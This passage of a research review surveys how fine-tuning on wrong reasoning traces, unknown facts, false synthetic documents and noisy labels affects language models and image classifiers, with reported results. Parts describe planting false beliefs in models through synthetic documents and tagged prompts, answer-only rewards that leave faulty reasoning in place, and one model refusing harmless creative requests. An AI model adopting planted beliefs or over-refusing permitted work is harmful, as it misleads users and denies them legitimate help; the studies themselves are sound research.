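Milder damage to the traces had a similar effect. When Puduppully and colleagues shuffled tokens in the traces at a rate of 10%, accuracy hardly changed, even on the longest problems. At 30%, accuracy fell from 98.8% to 74.9% on problems with fifteen operations, and from 58% to 27.8% on those with twenty-three.

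### Wrong answers after mostly sound reasoning

Researchers usually judge a model-written solution by its final answer and discard it if the answer is wrong. Chandra and colleagues trained models on solutions that would normally be discarded. They had Gemma-2-27B-IT write many solutions to each problem and sorted them by final answer. They then fine-tuned smaller base models on three datasets: human solutions, model solutions with right answers, and model solutions with wrong answers.

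| Test and model | Four examples in the prompt, no fine-tuning | Human solutions | Model solutions, right answers | Model solutions, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Gemma-2-2B | 25% | 29% | 38% | 40% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 39% | 58% | 59% |
| MATH500, Gemma-2-2B | 17% | 17% | 23% | 19% |
| Countdown, Gemma-2-2B | 6% | – | 36% | 16% |
| Countdown, Llama-3.1-8B | 16% | – | 38% | 21% |

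On GSM8K, training on solutions with wrong answers worked better than training on correct human solutions. But the human solutions were a weak baseline, since Llama-3.1-8B scored no higher after training on them than with four examples in its prompt. The datasets were also small, with 594 solutions each, because the larger model rarely got these problems wrong.

The scores after fine-tuning are each model's highest during training, so they don't show any later decline. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, Llama-3.1-8B had a higher best score with wrong answers (23%) than with human solutions (19%), but a lower average score (15% compared with 17%).

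Part of the advantage came from the wording of the solutions. Chandra and colleagues had the larger model reword the human solutions for MATH without changing the mathematics. Training on the reworded solutions instead of the originals raised Gemma-2-2B's score from 17% to 20% and Gemma-2-9B's from 30% to 37%. For Gemma-2-9B, this was higher than with either kind of model-written solution. The base models already gave model-written text a higher probability than human-written text, which may have made it easier to learn from.

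Comparing the two sets of model solutions removes most of this difference in style, and the effect of correctness then depends on the task. On GSM8K, wrong answers made almost no difference. In Countdown, the task is to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 57 from 50, 42, 63 and 86 by computing 86 − 50 + 63 − 42. Wrong answers roughly halved the score on this task. A solution that misses the target may contain correct arithmetic, but it has failed at the search that the model needed to learn. Fine-tuning on these failed solutions was still better than no fine-tuning.

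A wrong answer often follows from reasoning that is mostly right. In one problem, a student has to choose four courses from English, algebra, geometry, history, art and Latin, including English and at least one mathematics course. One solution correctly split the choices into those with both mathematics courses, only algebra and only geometry, but counted 3, 6 and 6 possibilities instead of 3, 3 and 3, and so answered 15 instead of 9. Another solution reached 9 by luck, because it counted the three choices with both mathematics courses three times. A filter that checks answers would keep only the second solution, even though the first would be the better training example.

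Chandra and colleagues inspected ten solutions of each kind by the 27-billion-parameter model. Six of those with wrong answers had only minor problems, and four of those with right answers had faulty reasoning. The sample is tiny, but it explains how discarded solutions can be useful. The researchers describe a dataset as a mixture,

P(y | x) = λ P_c(y | x) + (1 − λ) P_e(y | x)

where P_c is the distribution of correct steps, P_e that of incorrect ones, and λ the share of steps that are correct. The share of right final answers says little about λ. A dataset can have no right answers and still consist mostly of correct steps.

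To lower λ directly, Chandra and colleagues asked the larger model for solutions that were wrong throughout. One problem asks how many lemons are needed for 4 gallons of lemonade if 24 lemons make 32 gallons. The flawed solution multiplies the ratio by the square root of 24, later divides by the cube root of 4, and arrives at 9.26 lemons instead of 3. The researchers mixed such solutions with ones that had correct answers and trained Gemma-2-2B on the mixtures. Its score on MATH500 fell from 23% with no deliberately flawed solutions to 18% when they made up a quarter of the data, 14% at half, 12% at three quarters and 8% when every solution was flawed.

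The last score is below the model's zero-shot score of 12% before fine-tuning. It is also far below the 19% the model reached after training on ordinary wrong answers, even though every final answer in both datasets was wrong. Style cannot explain the difference, because the base model predicted both kinds of solution about equally well.

Training on traces that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning can also harm models, according to *EntroCoT* (2026), which describes a method for correcting such traces.

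### Why some experiments find a steady decline

Misra and colleagues ran the most systematic test of this kind, fine-tuning a single model, OLMo-2-1B, on 361 versions of the data. One version was entirely correct. The other 360 covered every combination of six types of mistake, two positions in the trace, three pairings of a correct or incorrect trace with a correct or incorrect answer, and ten error rates. The types of mistake were ones they had found in the model's own failed solutions. The traces came from GSM8K, and a program carried each mistake through the later calculations.

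Accuracy after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) fell steadily as the share of corrupted examples rose, from 43.6% with none corrupted to 13.8% with all corrupted. These figures are averages over the different kinds of corruption and allow two attempts per problem. Before fine-tuning, the model solved 22% of problems in one attempt, so training on fully corrupted data made it worse. With the most harmful kind of corruption, accuracy fell almost to zero.

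This decline seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that performance fell by only 4.3 points when 70% of digits were wrong. One difference is that their wrong digits were local and scattered. The correct digit remained the most common one, and the words and order of the argument stayed the same. Misra and colleagues' mistakes carried forward into later steps, as in Havrilla and Iyer's dynamic noise, and some followed a rule. For operator errors, for example, the program always swapped addition with subtraction and multiplication with division, a rule that a model can learn as readily as the correct one.

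The results for different types of mistake partly support this explanation. Accuracy fell most slowly when the program inserted a random number between 1 and 1,000, which is close to a random error. The program also drew its calculation errors at random, but these did more harm, so the scatter of the wrong values cannot be the only factor.

Corrupting the first calculation did more harm than corrupting the last, as one would expect if errors do more damage when more steps depend on them.

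Sound traces with wrong final answers did the most harm, followed by wrong traces with wrong answers. Wrong traces with right answers did the least. This order makes sense for a test that scores only the answer. When a sound trace ends in an unrelated answer, the model learns to disregard its own correct working. Training on a wrong trace with a right answer still favours the correct answer. The swapped traces for mazes and word problems were also wrong traces paired with right answers, which helps to explain why models could tolerate them.

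The models also differed in how well they could do mathematics before training on the traces. Li and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model could already solve most of the problems in several of its tests. OLMo-2-1B failed most school problems on its first attempt, and Gemma-2-2B failed most of the competition problems in MATH500. A model that can already do the mathematics may learn mainly the form of a solution from the traces, while a weaker model must also learn the mathematics from them. If so, pre-training would be an important source of robustness. The studies cannot show this, however, because the models also differ in size and earlier fine-tuning, and the researchers corrupted the traces in different ways.

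### Reinforcement learning after corrupted fine-tuning

Misra and colleagues then continued training all 361 models with reinforcement learning. Their method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write several solutions to each problem, in this case eight. A program checks the final answers, and each solution receives an advantage

A = (r − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

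where r is the reward and the mean and standard deviation cover all eight solutions. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and two of the eight are right, the right solutions each get an advantage of about 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training makes the tokens of solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those of the others less likely. If all eight solutions are wrong, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that problem.

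After reinforcement learning, accuracy returned to about 60% at every error rate. The model that started from correct data reached 60.7%, and the worst of the others was only 1.8 points lower. Accuracy after SFT had almost no correlation with accuracy after reinforcement learning.

The reward relied on correct answers to 7,473 GSM8K problems, including those whose solutions the researchers had corrupted for SFT, so the recovery does not mean that the wrong targets had been harmless. The model also had some ability to build on, since it could often find a correct solution, though not reliably. With reinforcement learning but no SFT, it solved 35% of test problems in two attempts and 80.1% in 32.

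SFT helped the reinforcement learning work. Without SFT, the model formatted its solutions badly, and the checker accepted only answers in a set form. With SFT on only eight three-line examples containing wrong sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26, the model reached a final score of 69.3%, well above the model that had started from thousands of correct GSM8K solutions.

The two starting points differ in the number and length of their examples as well as their correctness, so the comparison doesn't show that wrong examples are better than right ones. The researchers suggest that long training on detailed solutions commits a model to particular methods and leaves it less able to discover others.

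A fairer comparison is with eight equally short examples whose sums were correct, which led to a final score of only 60.9%. But this gap of more than eight points did not persist with larger sets of such examples, and correct sums sometimes led to slightly higher scores. Much of the gap may therefore be due to chance.

All these results come from one small model and one dataset of school problems. The method also works only on questions whose answers a program can check, which excludes much of what people ask a chatbot.

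Rewarding only the final answer can also leave faulty reasoning in place. When Valmeekam and colleagues applied GRPO to a maze model that had learned from correct traces, its accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

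## Experiments with facts the model does not know

Experiments since 2024 have confirmed that even true fine-tuning targets can damage a model if it does not know the facts behind them. Researchers disagree about whether the model learns to guess or loses facts it used to know.

### True targets with the effect of errors

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned Google's base model PaLM 2-S for 50 epochs on 6,142 short factual questions, all with correct answers. They varied only how well the base model already knew the answers, which they judged from its replies to ten different prompts for each question. The test questions were about other people and places, so the model could answer them only from what it had learned in pre-training.

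| Facts in the training data | Base model's most probable answer | Test accuracy at the best point | Test accuracy after 50 epochs | Accuracy on highly known test facts after 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always right | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | Sometimes right | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | Never right, but some sampled answers are | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
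| Unknown | Never right, nor is any sampled answer | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

When fine-tuned only on unknown facts, the model at its best point still answered 95.6% of the questions that the base model had always answered correctly, so it could learn the form of the task from facts it did not know. Its accuracy on these questions fell later, as it learned the facts themselves, and after 50 epochs it failed 44% of them.

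Training on mixtures of known and unknown facts showed the same pattern. The model fitted the known examples much sooner than the unknown ones. Accuracy peaked, usually after five to ten epochs, when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples made almost no difference to accuracy at that point, but a large difference after 50 epochs. The largest falls in accuracy were 14 points on the kinds of question in the training data and six points on other kinds, such as who founded a company.

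Gekhman and colleagues summarized the results for mixtures in a regression:

accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the share of the training set made up of known examples the model has fitted, and u is the same share for unknown examples. If half the examples are unknown and the model learns all of them, the predicted fall is 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points. The measured fall for such a mixture was also 4.2 points, from 43.0% to 38.8%.

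Targets that are true but unknown to the model therefore behave much like random errors, which a model also learns late, but learning them does more harm. Du and colleagues' addition model could still solve new problems after memorizing wrong sums because it had a general rule to apply. No such rule gives people's birthplaces, so a model that loses access to one cannot work it out from the others.

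One remedy was to replace the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". With half the training questions unknown, the model then answered 58.7% of the test questions at its best point in training and got 61.8% of those right. That is about 36% of all test questions right and 22% wrong, compared with 43% right and 57% wrong after training on the true answers. The remedy therefore reduced wrong answers much more than correct ones. Accuracy on the questions the model answered stayed at 61.8% through 50 epochs.

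Surprisingly, the best results in the table came from training on facts the base model knew less reliably, rather than those it knew best. This was mainly because such training improved the model's accuracy on test questions of the same kind from 60.1% to 69.9%. The choice of examples thus affected how well the model could retrieve its knowledge as well as the style of its answers.

### How facts enter the weights

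*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) describes how a small transformer learned facts when trained from scratch on invented biographies, which gave each person six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. The model first learned how common each birthplace or employer was in the population. Its accuracy on individuals then stayed near zero for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people. During this plateau, the attention layers learned to pick out a person's name when predicting an attribute. The model learned facts about individuals only after the plateau.

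As soon as the model had learned facts about some people, it also became overconfident about people who were not in its training data. It predicted a particular employer for each of them, when the best available prediction was the distribution of employers across the population. It was still less confident about these people than about those it had learned about, so its probabilities gave some indication of which answers to trust.

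The researchers then took a model that had learned facts about 64,000 people and fine-tuned it on biographies of new people. Its performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing old biographies into the new data reduced the final loss of knowledge but did not prevent the initial collapse. The model's attention patterns hardly changed, and a toy network without attention behaved the same way. Zucchet and colleagues therefore place most of the damage in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and seem to store associations between names and attributes.

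### Guessing or forgetting

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the 2024 experiment with newer models and looked for the cause. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it knew well and 8,000 it did not, then tested it on other facts it had known well. Accuracy on these other facts peaked at 93% within the first two epochs, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. When the training data contained only known facts, accuracy did not fall.

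| Weights that training could change | New facts learned | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All, with only known facts in the data | – | 95.8% |

Training only the attention layers taught the model to answer questions but almost none of the new facts. This is useful if the facts in the fine-tuning data are incidental. For cases where the model should learn them, the researchers propose self-distillation. They first fine-tune for one epoch on known facts, which teaches the form of the task, and keep a frozen copy of the result. They then train on all the data with the loss

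L = L_SFT + λ · KL(frozen copy ‖ current model)

where the second term measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the frozen copy, and λ sets its weight. With this penalty, accuracy on held-out facts fell by only about two points, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as before. LoRA and penalties on changes to the weights helped much less. They left accuracy between 78% and 84%, compared with 91% for self-distillation. LoRA's resistance to scattered wrong labels therefore did not extend to this kind of damage.

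The effect was smaller with ordinary fine-tuning data. After standard SFT on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions, the same model answered 79.5% of held-out factual questions correctly, compared with 82.0% for the base model. With self-distillation it answered 85.2% correctly, and an automated judge rated its general answers at least as highly.

To find out why fine-tuning on new facts lowers accuracy on old ones, Kaplan and colleagues compared new facts about two kinds of invented place. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all of these facts, even when there were a million. With a million realistic names, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points, whereas with codes it never fell by more than four. Names that mixed the two kinds caused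 intermediate falls. With 10,000 facts, accuracy fell by 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points across the four types of name, and the fall was larger for names that the original model represented more similarly to real city names.

A simple model of memory accounts for this order. Suppose that the network stores each fact as a link between its representation of a name and an answer. Learning one new fact then changes the score of an answer for an old name by

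Δs = η · A · ρ

where η is the learning rate, A measures how far the update favours that answer, and ρ is the overlap between the representations of the two names. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece pushes the answer for Milan towards Greece, because the names have similar representations. For a random code, ρ is small and so is the push. Over many new facts, pushes in different directions partly cancel, and their combined size grows roughly with the square root of the number of facts. The model loses an old fact when this combined push exceeds the lead of the right answer, so facts it holds with more confidence should survive longer.

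Kaplan and colleagues take the difference between names and codes as evidence that the model is not just learning to answer without knowledge, since both kinds of fact would teach that habit equally. Their argument is reasonable but not conclusive. A model could learn to guess about things with odd codes for names without also guessing about familiar places such as Milan. Their test also counts only questions that the model used to answer correctly, whereas a habit of guessing should show most clearly on questions whose answers it never knew, where it could respond "I don't know" instead.

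### Fitting the targets to the model

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested how models respond when they lack an answer. Their method, Recall Rewrite, removes from each target whatever the base model does not know. It works in four steps:

1. Another language model splits the target into separate claims and writes five questions about each factual one.
2. The base model answers every question twice.
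3. A claim counts as known if at least two questions receive an answer that supports it and no more than two receive one that contradicts it.
4. The other language model rewrites the target without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains.

The researchers applied this to 3,468 conversations from OpenAssistant, a volunteer-written dataset, and fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the result. About 79% of the factual claims counted as known. They then asked the model to describe 500 entities of many kinds and write biographies of 500 people, and checked its claims against web pages or Wikipedia.

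| Test and training targets | Refusals | Claims with support | Share of claims with support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed entities, original targets | 2 | 8,059 | 76.6% |
| Mixed entities, rewritten targets | 55 | 6,157 | 84.2% |
| Biographies, original targets | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| Biographies, rewritten targets | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

On the biographies, these figures imply that unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to 2,000, while supported claims fell by half. The study's main score shows a larger improvement, from 34.1 to 76.4, but it counts every refusal as entirely accurate, and much of the gain came from the model saying less. Average performance on programming, mathematics, instruction following and common misconceptions fell by only 0.9 points, and part of that drop came from the model refusing some harmless requests for creative writing.

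Rewriting changes the length and style of targets as well as their facts, so Becker and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison. They kept the questions and the number of refusals (302) in the training data the same and varied which factual claims remained in the other answers. With only known claims, the model refused 214 of the 500 biographies. It refused 13 when half the claims were unknown and four when all were unknown. The share of supported claims fell from 51.8% to 39.5% and 39.1%, respectively. The refusal examples had little effect when other examples trained the model to assert things it did not know. This is better evidence for a habit of guessing than a fall in accuracy on known facts would be, although it comes from one model and the answers also became somewhat shorter as unknown claims replaced known ones.

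A good fine-tuning target apparently has to be both true and known to the model. An older method, FLAME, replaces human answers to factual questions with the base model's own, which are likely to match its knowledge but include its mistakes. In Becker and colleagues' tests, FLAME did no better than the original targets. When they checked the base model's answers against Wikipedia and removed unsupported claims, the share of supported claims in the fine-tuned model's biographies rose from 34.0% to 42.3%.

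### Which questions suffer

The damage is uneven. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used further pre-training to teach Qwen2.5-1.5B four facts about each of 2,000 invented people. They then fine-tuned it to answer questions about half of these people and tested it on the other half. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, all the questions about one attribute, such as university, concerned people the model had never encountered.

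Accuracy on the affected attribute fell from an average of 54.0% to 24.9%. On the other three attributes, for which the training data still contained known facts, it fell by only about 1.5 points. On questions about the real world, which the fine-tuning data did not cover, it fell from 19.9% to 16.4%. An experiment with real facts gave a similar pattern. Accuracy fell by an average of 36.9% on the affected kind of fact, 3.3% on the other kinds in the training data and 6.9% on a wider set of questions.

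A small number of unknown facts did much more harm when the data contained no known facts of the same kind. The overall share of unknown facts can therefore be as misleading as an overall error rate.

Training on unknown facts in one reasoning task also harmed tasks with similar wording more than tasks with the same meaning. Performance fell by 16.6% on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, and by 6.7% on tasks with different wording but the same meaning. This agrees with Kaplan and colleagues' finding that similar names interfere with each other.

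Dang and colleagues attribute the errors to a shift in attention. Models that had learned unknown facts attended less to the person's name in a question and more to the words around it. Adding a penalty for changes in the attention layers' output reduced the harm, as did ending the training with known facts. When known facts made up 20% of the data and came last, accuracy approached that of a model trained only on known facts. The same examples in random order helped less. The recovery extended to kinds of fact that were missing from the final examples, which suggests that much of the model's knowledge had been temporarily inaccessible rather than lost.

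This explanation seems to contradict Zucchet and colleagues, who found attention stable and blamed the feed-forward layers. The two may be compatible, because changes in feed-forward layers alter the representations that later attention layers receive, which can redirect attention even when the attention layers' own weights stay fixed. Kaplan and colleagues obtained the full loss of accuracy by training feed-forward layers alone. But the models differed greatly in size and training, and nobody has tested both explanations on the same model.

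### Targets that contradict a firm belief

A model may also lack a fact because it has learned something that conflicts with it. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, checked which training examples models still got wrong after the loss had stopped falling. They turned each target into a multiple-choice question and counted an example as unlearned if the model chose the right answer in fewer than a fifth of its attempts. On average across ten datasets, 15.3% of the examples were unlearned.

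The researchers name five causes, including contradictions within the data, too little training on rare patterns, and a base model that is already confident of a wrong answer, which is then hard to correct. For this last cause, they continued pre-training on reliable texts about the subject, then repeated the fine-tuning. Accuracy on four benchmarks rose by 1.6 to 2.8 points.

These gains are only indirect evidence that firm beliefs resist correct targets, because further pre-training also supplies facts that the model lacked. A model that has not learned a fact may still be able to learn it. Gekhman and colleagues' model eventually reproduced every training answer, though only after many more epochs than developers normally use. A multiple-choice question may also miss something that a model learned as free text.

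If confident beliefs resist change, a model that is confident in a correct answer should also resist training on a false one. Xue and colleagues report no test of this. The training loss gives little reason to expect such resistance, because targets that the model assigns low probability produce large updates whether its belief is true or false. Any resistance must come from other examples and from the strength of what the model learned earlier, and it would preserve misconceptions as readily as knowledge.

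*Believe It or Not* (2025) describes experiments in fine-tuning models on synthetic documents that repeated a falsehood to make the models believe it. In some versions, a notice at the top of every document stated that its contents were false. One notice said that the document came from "Makebelievistan", and another listed the false parts. Training still changed the models' beliefs. The notices weakened the effect for egregious falsehoods but not for more plausible ones. Notices in synthetic conversations gave the same result.

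These results may mean that pre-training protects a model mainly against claims that conflict with much of what it has learned. A plausible falsehood conflicts with little of it, and the loss rewards the model for predicting the document's claims regardless of the notice. The documents also repeated the same falsehood, so the error was systematic. Most fine-tuning sets contain a given factual mistake only once or a few times, so these experiments do not show that a single false target would change something the model has learned firmly.

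Models can even learn to accept false statements marked with special tags in the prompt. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model on synthetic documents about many false facts, where each document began with its fact between the tags. The aim was for the model to treat any new statement between the tags as it treats facts from pre-training. On some tests this worked nearly as well as fine-tuning separately on each fact, and on others it worked less well. The model accepted more false statements when it was trained on more facts.

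### How much knowledge fine-tuning can add

Models can learn new facts in fine-tuning, so the claim that knowledge comes only from pre-training is too strong. Kaplan and colleagues' models learned nearly all of 8,000 real facts and a million invented ones. However, the researchers tested recall with the same questions used in training, which does not show that a model could use the facts in other contexts. The models also learned the new facts later than the task and, without special measures, forgot other facts in the process.

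Fine-tuning works better on facts the model partly learned in pre-training. Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a model on people who appeared rarely in its pre-training data. Its accuracy on them rose from about 50% to nearly 70%, without the sudden loss caused by fine-tuning on new people.

Li, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Gradual Learning*, fine-tuned two models only on facts that the models sometimes answered correctly. Afterwards, Qwen2-7B could at least sometimes answer 3.4% of the questions it had previously always failed, and LLaMA3-8B 8.3%, although the training data did not include the answers. The researchers suggest that the models inferred some of these facts from others, but some changes would also occur by chance when testing the same model twice. Both models also got worse on some facts they had previously always answered correctly. Their most probable answer was now wrong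 under every prompt for about 9% of these facts with Qwen2-7B, but only about 1% with LLaMA3-8B.

For SFT as developers usually practise it, the evidence supports the weaker claim that pre-training supplies most of a model's facts and fine-tuning mainly changes how reliably the model retrieves them. The argument that wrong targets are harmless also requires fine-tuning to leave existing knowledge in place and usable, but in these experiments even correct targets could make a model fail questions it could previously answer.

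## Comparisons that change the pre-training

Most of the experiments so far changed the errors and left the model's pre-training alone, so they don't show how much more damage the errors would have done without pre-training. To find that out, researchers have to keep the errors the same and change the pre-training. Comparing two published models is a poor way to do this, because they usually differ in several ways at once. For instance, LLaMA 2's score fell further than LLaMA 1's when every target was wrong, but LLaMA 2 also started from a higher score and had different pre-training data. A better comparison is between a pre-trained network and one of the same design that starts from random weights.

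### Image classifiers with and without pre-training

For image classifiers, pre-training usually means training first on a large collection of other pictures, such as ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) pre-trained on a lower-resolution version of ImageNet, then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 categories. They replaced from 0% to 100% of the labels with random ones, in steps of 10%, and averaged the test error across these levels.

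Pre-training lowered the average error from 28.7% to 15.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 55.4% to 39.1% on CIFAR-100. Even a classifier that made no mistakes until every label was random would have averaged 4.5% on CIFAR-10, so pre-training removed about half of the avoidable error. When the researchers removed 153 related categories from the pre-training data, the average error on CIFAR-10 was 14.5%, so the gain did not come from having already seen similar pictures.

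However, the pre-trained networks trained on the faulty labels for 10 epochs at a low learning rate, while the others trained for 100 epochs at a rate 100 times higher. Since networks memorize wrong labels late in training, some of the benefit may have come from stopping sooner. In practice this is still a benefit of pre-training, because a network that starts from random weights needs longer to learn the task. But the comparison does not show that pre-trained weights resist wrong labels better over the same amount of training.

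In *Pre-Train To Gain*, Szczeinca, Pellegrino and Fieguth (2025) trained every network for the same 10 epochs on the faulty labels. One group started from random weights and another from ImageNet weights. A third group first trained on the CIFAR-10 images without labels, by learning to match differently cropped and coloured versions of the same picture. The label errors were random, with each wrong category equally likely.

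| Wrong labels | Random weights | ImageNet pre-training | Pre-training on the same images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 89.4% | 88.6% |
| 20% | 80.4% | 87.3% | 86.5% |
| 40% | 73.0% | 81.9% | 82.8% |
| 60% | 59.5% | 74.0% | 77.5% |
| 80% | 27.3% | 33.7% | 57.2% |

At an error rate of 60%, networks without pre-training lost 24 points of accuracy compared with clean labels, while those pre-trained on ImageNet lost 15 and those pre-trained on the same images lost 11. At 80%, the loss was about 56 points with or without ImageNet pre-training, but 31 points with pre-training on the same images. The content of the pre-training data therefore mattered a great deal when most labels were wrong. The advantage of pre-training also lasted when training continued for 100 epochs. On CIFAR-100 with 60% of the labels wrong, the networks without pre-training soon began to memorize the errors and lost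 accuracy quickly, while the pre-trained ones declined more slowly.

Pre-training helped much less against mistakes made by people. Szczeinca and colleagues repeated the comparison with human labels, about 40% of which were wrong. Pre-training on the same images raised accuracy by 6.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.7 on CIFAR-100. The gains were almost as large with clean labels (5.4 and 3.2 points), so pre-training gave hardly any additional protection against human errors. With random errors at the same rate, the gains were 9.8 and 9.0 points. The pre-training lasted only half as long in the tests with human labels, but the researchers found that most of the benefit came within that time.

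Gu, Masotto and colleagues (2021), in *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise*, found that pre-training gave more protection against errors that cluster on difficult images. They trained a set of imperfect classifiers and used the classifiers' predictions as labels. As the error rate rose, accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on a set of cat and dog photographs fell more slowly with ImageNet pre-training. By the researchers' own measure, these simulated errors are only slightly closer to human errors than random ones are, so the two results can both be right.

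Gu and colleagues also tried the method on PatchCamelyon, a set of microscope images of lymph nodes. ImageNet pre-training did not improve accuracy there when the labels were faulty. They suggest that tissue samples look too different from ImageNet's photographs for the pre-trained features to help.

### Language models with and without pre-training

Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021) made the same comparison with BERT in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*. The task was to find names in news reports and classify them as people, places, organizations or other things. The researchers shuffled up to half of the training labels at random and tracked the model's performance across epochs.

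One study divides BERT's fine-tuning into three phases. In the fitting phase, performance rises quickly on both the training data and new text. In the settling phase, performance levels off for several epochs. BERT has not yet learned the wrong labels and usually predicts the right ones instead. In the memorization phase, it learns the wrong labels and gets worse on new text. With 30% of the labels wrong, performance during the settling phase was only 0.9% lower than with clean labels. The settling phase was shorter when there were more errors.

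A BERT model with random initial weights performed worse overall, and its performance did not level off before it began to learn the wrong labels. Pre-training therefore made it less important exactly when to stop training, since a developer could stop at any point over several epochs and get nearly the best result. It also helped the model retain what it had learned. The pre-trained BERT later failed on 3% of the examples it had once classified correctly, compared with 10% for the model without pre-training.

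This resistance to errors also made BERT worse at learning rare categories. It needed about 25 examples of a category before it predicted that category at all, and about 100 before it did so with reasonable accuracy. A few correct labels of a rare category look much like random mistakes, and the model did not learn from either.

Pre-training does not always produce a settling phase. In Tänzer and colleagues' experiments, an image classifier pre-trained on ImageNet began to memorize wrong labels immediately. The protection also does not clearly extend to real annotation errors, since *NoiseBench* (2024) reports that a smaller version of BERT overfits them with or without pre-training.

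Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022), in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, tested ten models and found the opposite effect, with pre-trained transformers less robust to noisy data than older kinds of language model. But the two groups differed in network design as well as training. Some of the older models also used word representations from earlier training on large amounts of text, which is a limited form of pre-training.

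### Resisting errors without any pre-training

A language model can learn the right answers before the wrong ones without pre-training, although the untrained BERT model might suggest otherwise. In *Reason to Rote*, Du and colleagues trained an addition model from random weights, and it gave correct sums for the mislabelled problems before it memorized the wrong ones. The results were similar with 2%, 5% and 10% of the labels wrong.

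The model also learned the correct answers before the wrong ones in a second task, which required it to combine two facts. To name the crush of Adam's mentor, for example, it had to recall that Drew is Adam's mentor and then that Drew has a crush on Helen. In the mislabelled examples, the answer was a random other person.

Du and colleagues then looked at how the model produced the wrong answers it had memorized. When they erased the mentor's identity from the model's internal representations, the model also became worse at recalling those answers. It had relied on the reasoning it used for other questions, which included working out who the mentor was, rather than linking each question directly to its wrong answer. This helps explain why memorizing a few errors did so little harm, since the model still needed the general method to produce them.

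Both tasks had an exact rule and plenty of correct examples. In the addition task, 38,000 of the 40,000 training sums were right, which was enough for a model to learn addition without pre-training. Recognizing names in news reports takes broader knowledge of language, and a fine-tuning set supplies little of it. Pre-training probably helps most when the correct pattern is too hard to learn from the fine-tuning data alone.

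### Stronger students with the same flawed labels

Another approach is to give the same flawed labels to models of different strength. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) did this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using models related to GPT-4 that differed in pre-training compute by up to seven orders of magnitude. They wanted to know whether people could one day supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used a weak model to stand in for the people.

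The experiment has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a weak model on correct labels, then have it label new examples. This model is the teacher.
2. Fine-tune a stronger model, the student, on the teacher's labels, including the wrong ones.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the stronger model on correct labels, to find out how well it could have done.

The researchers summarize the result as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

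PGR = (student − teacher) / (strong model with correct labels − teacher)

A PGR of 0 means that the student did no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means that it did as well as it would have with correct labels. In one test with image classifiers, the teacher was right 56.6% of the time and the student 60.7%. The same student model reached 63.7% when trained on correct labels, so the student trained on the teacher's labels recovered 4.1 of a possible 7.1 points, a PGR of about 0.58.

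A stronger student in the same test reached 64.2%, but its PGR was only 41% because it could have reached 74.9% with correct labels. It answered more questions correctly than the first student but also lost more to the teacher's mistakes. Unlike accuracy alone, PGR separates the harm done by errors from the student's general ability.

Results with the language models varied by task. On 22 sets of questions about language, ethics and common sense, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, the share recovered ranged from almost zero with the weakest teachers to over 40% when teacher and student were close in strength. Larger students recovered a smaller share, the reverse of the pattern on the language tasks. When predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, students usually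 recovered about 10% of the gap and hardly ever more than 20%.

On the language tasks, larger students also copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes, although they had more capacity to memorize them. This fits the common view that pre-training protects models from such errors, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of pre-training from that of model size, because students with more pre-training compute are normally larger too. The result also seems to conflict with Cho's finding for LLaMA 2, perhaps because a weak teacher's labels are still mostly right.

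Students eventually learned their teachers' errors. When the student was much stronger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the data once. Stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks, but finding that moment required correct labels. LoRA brought no improvement.

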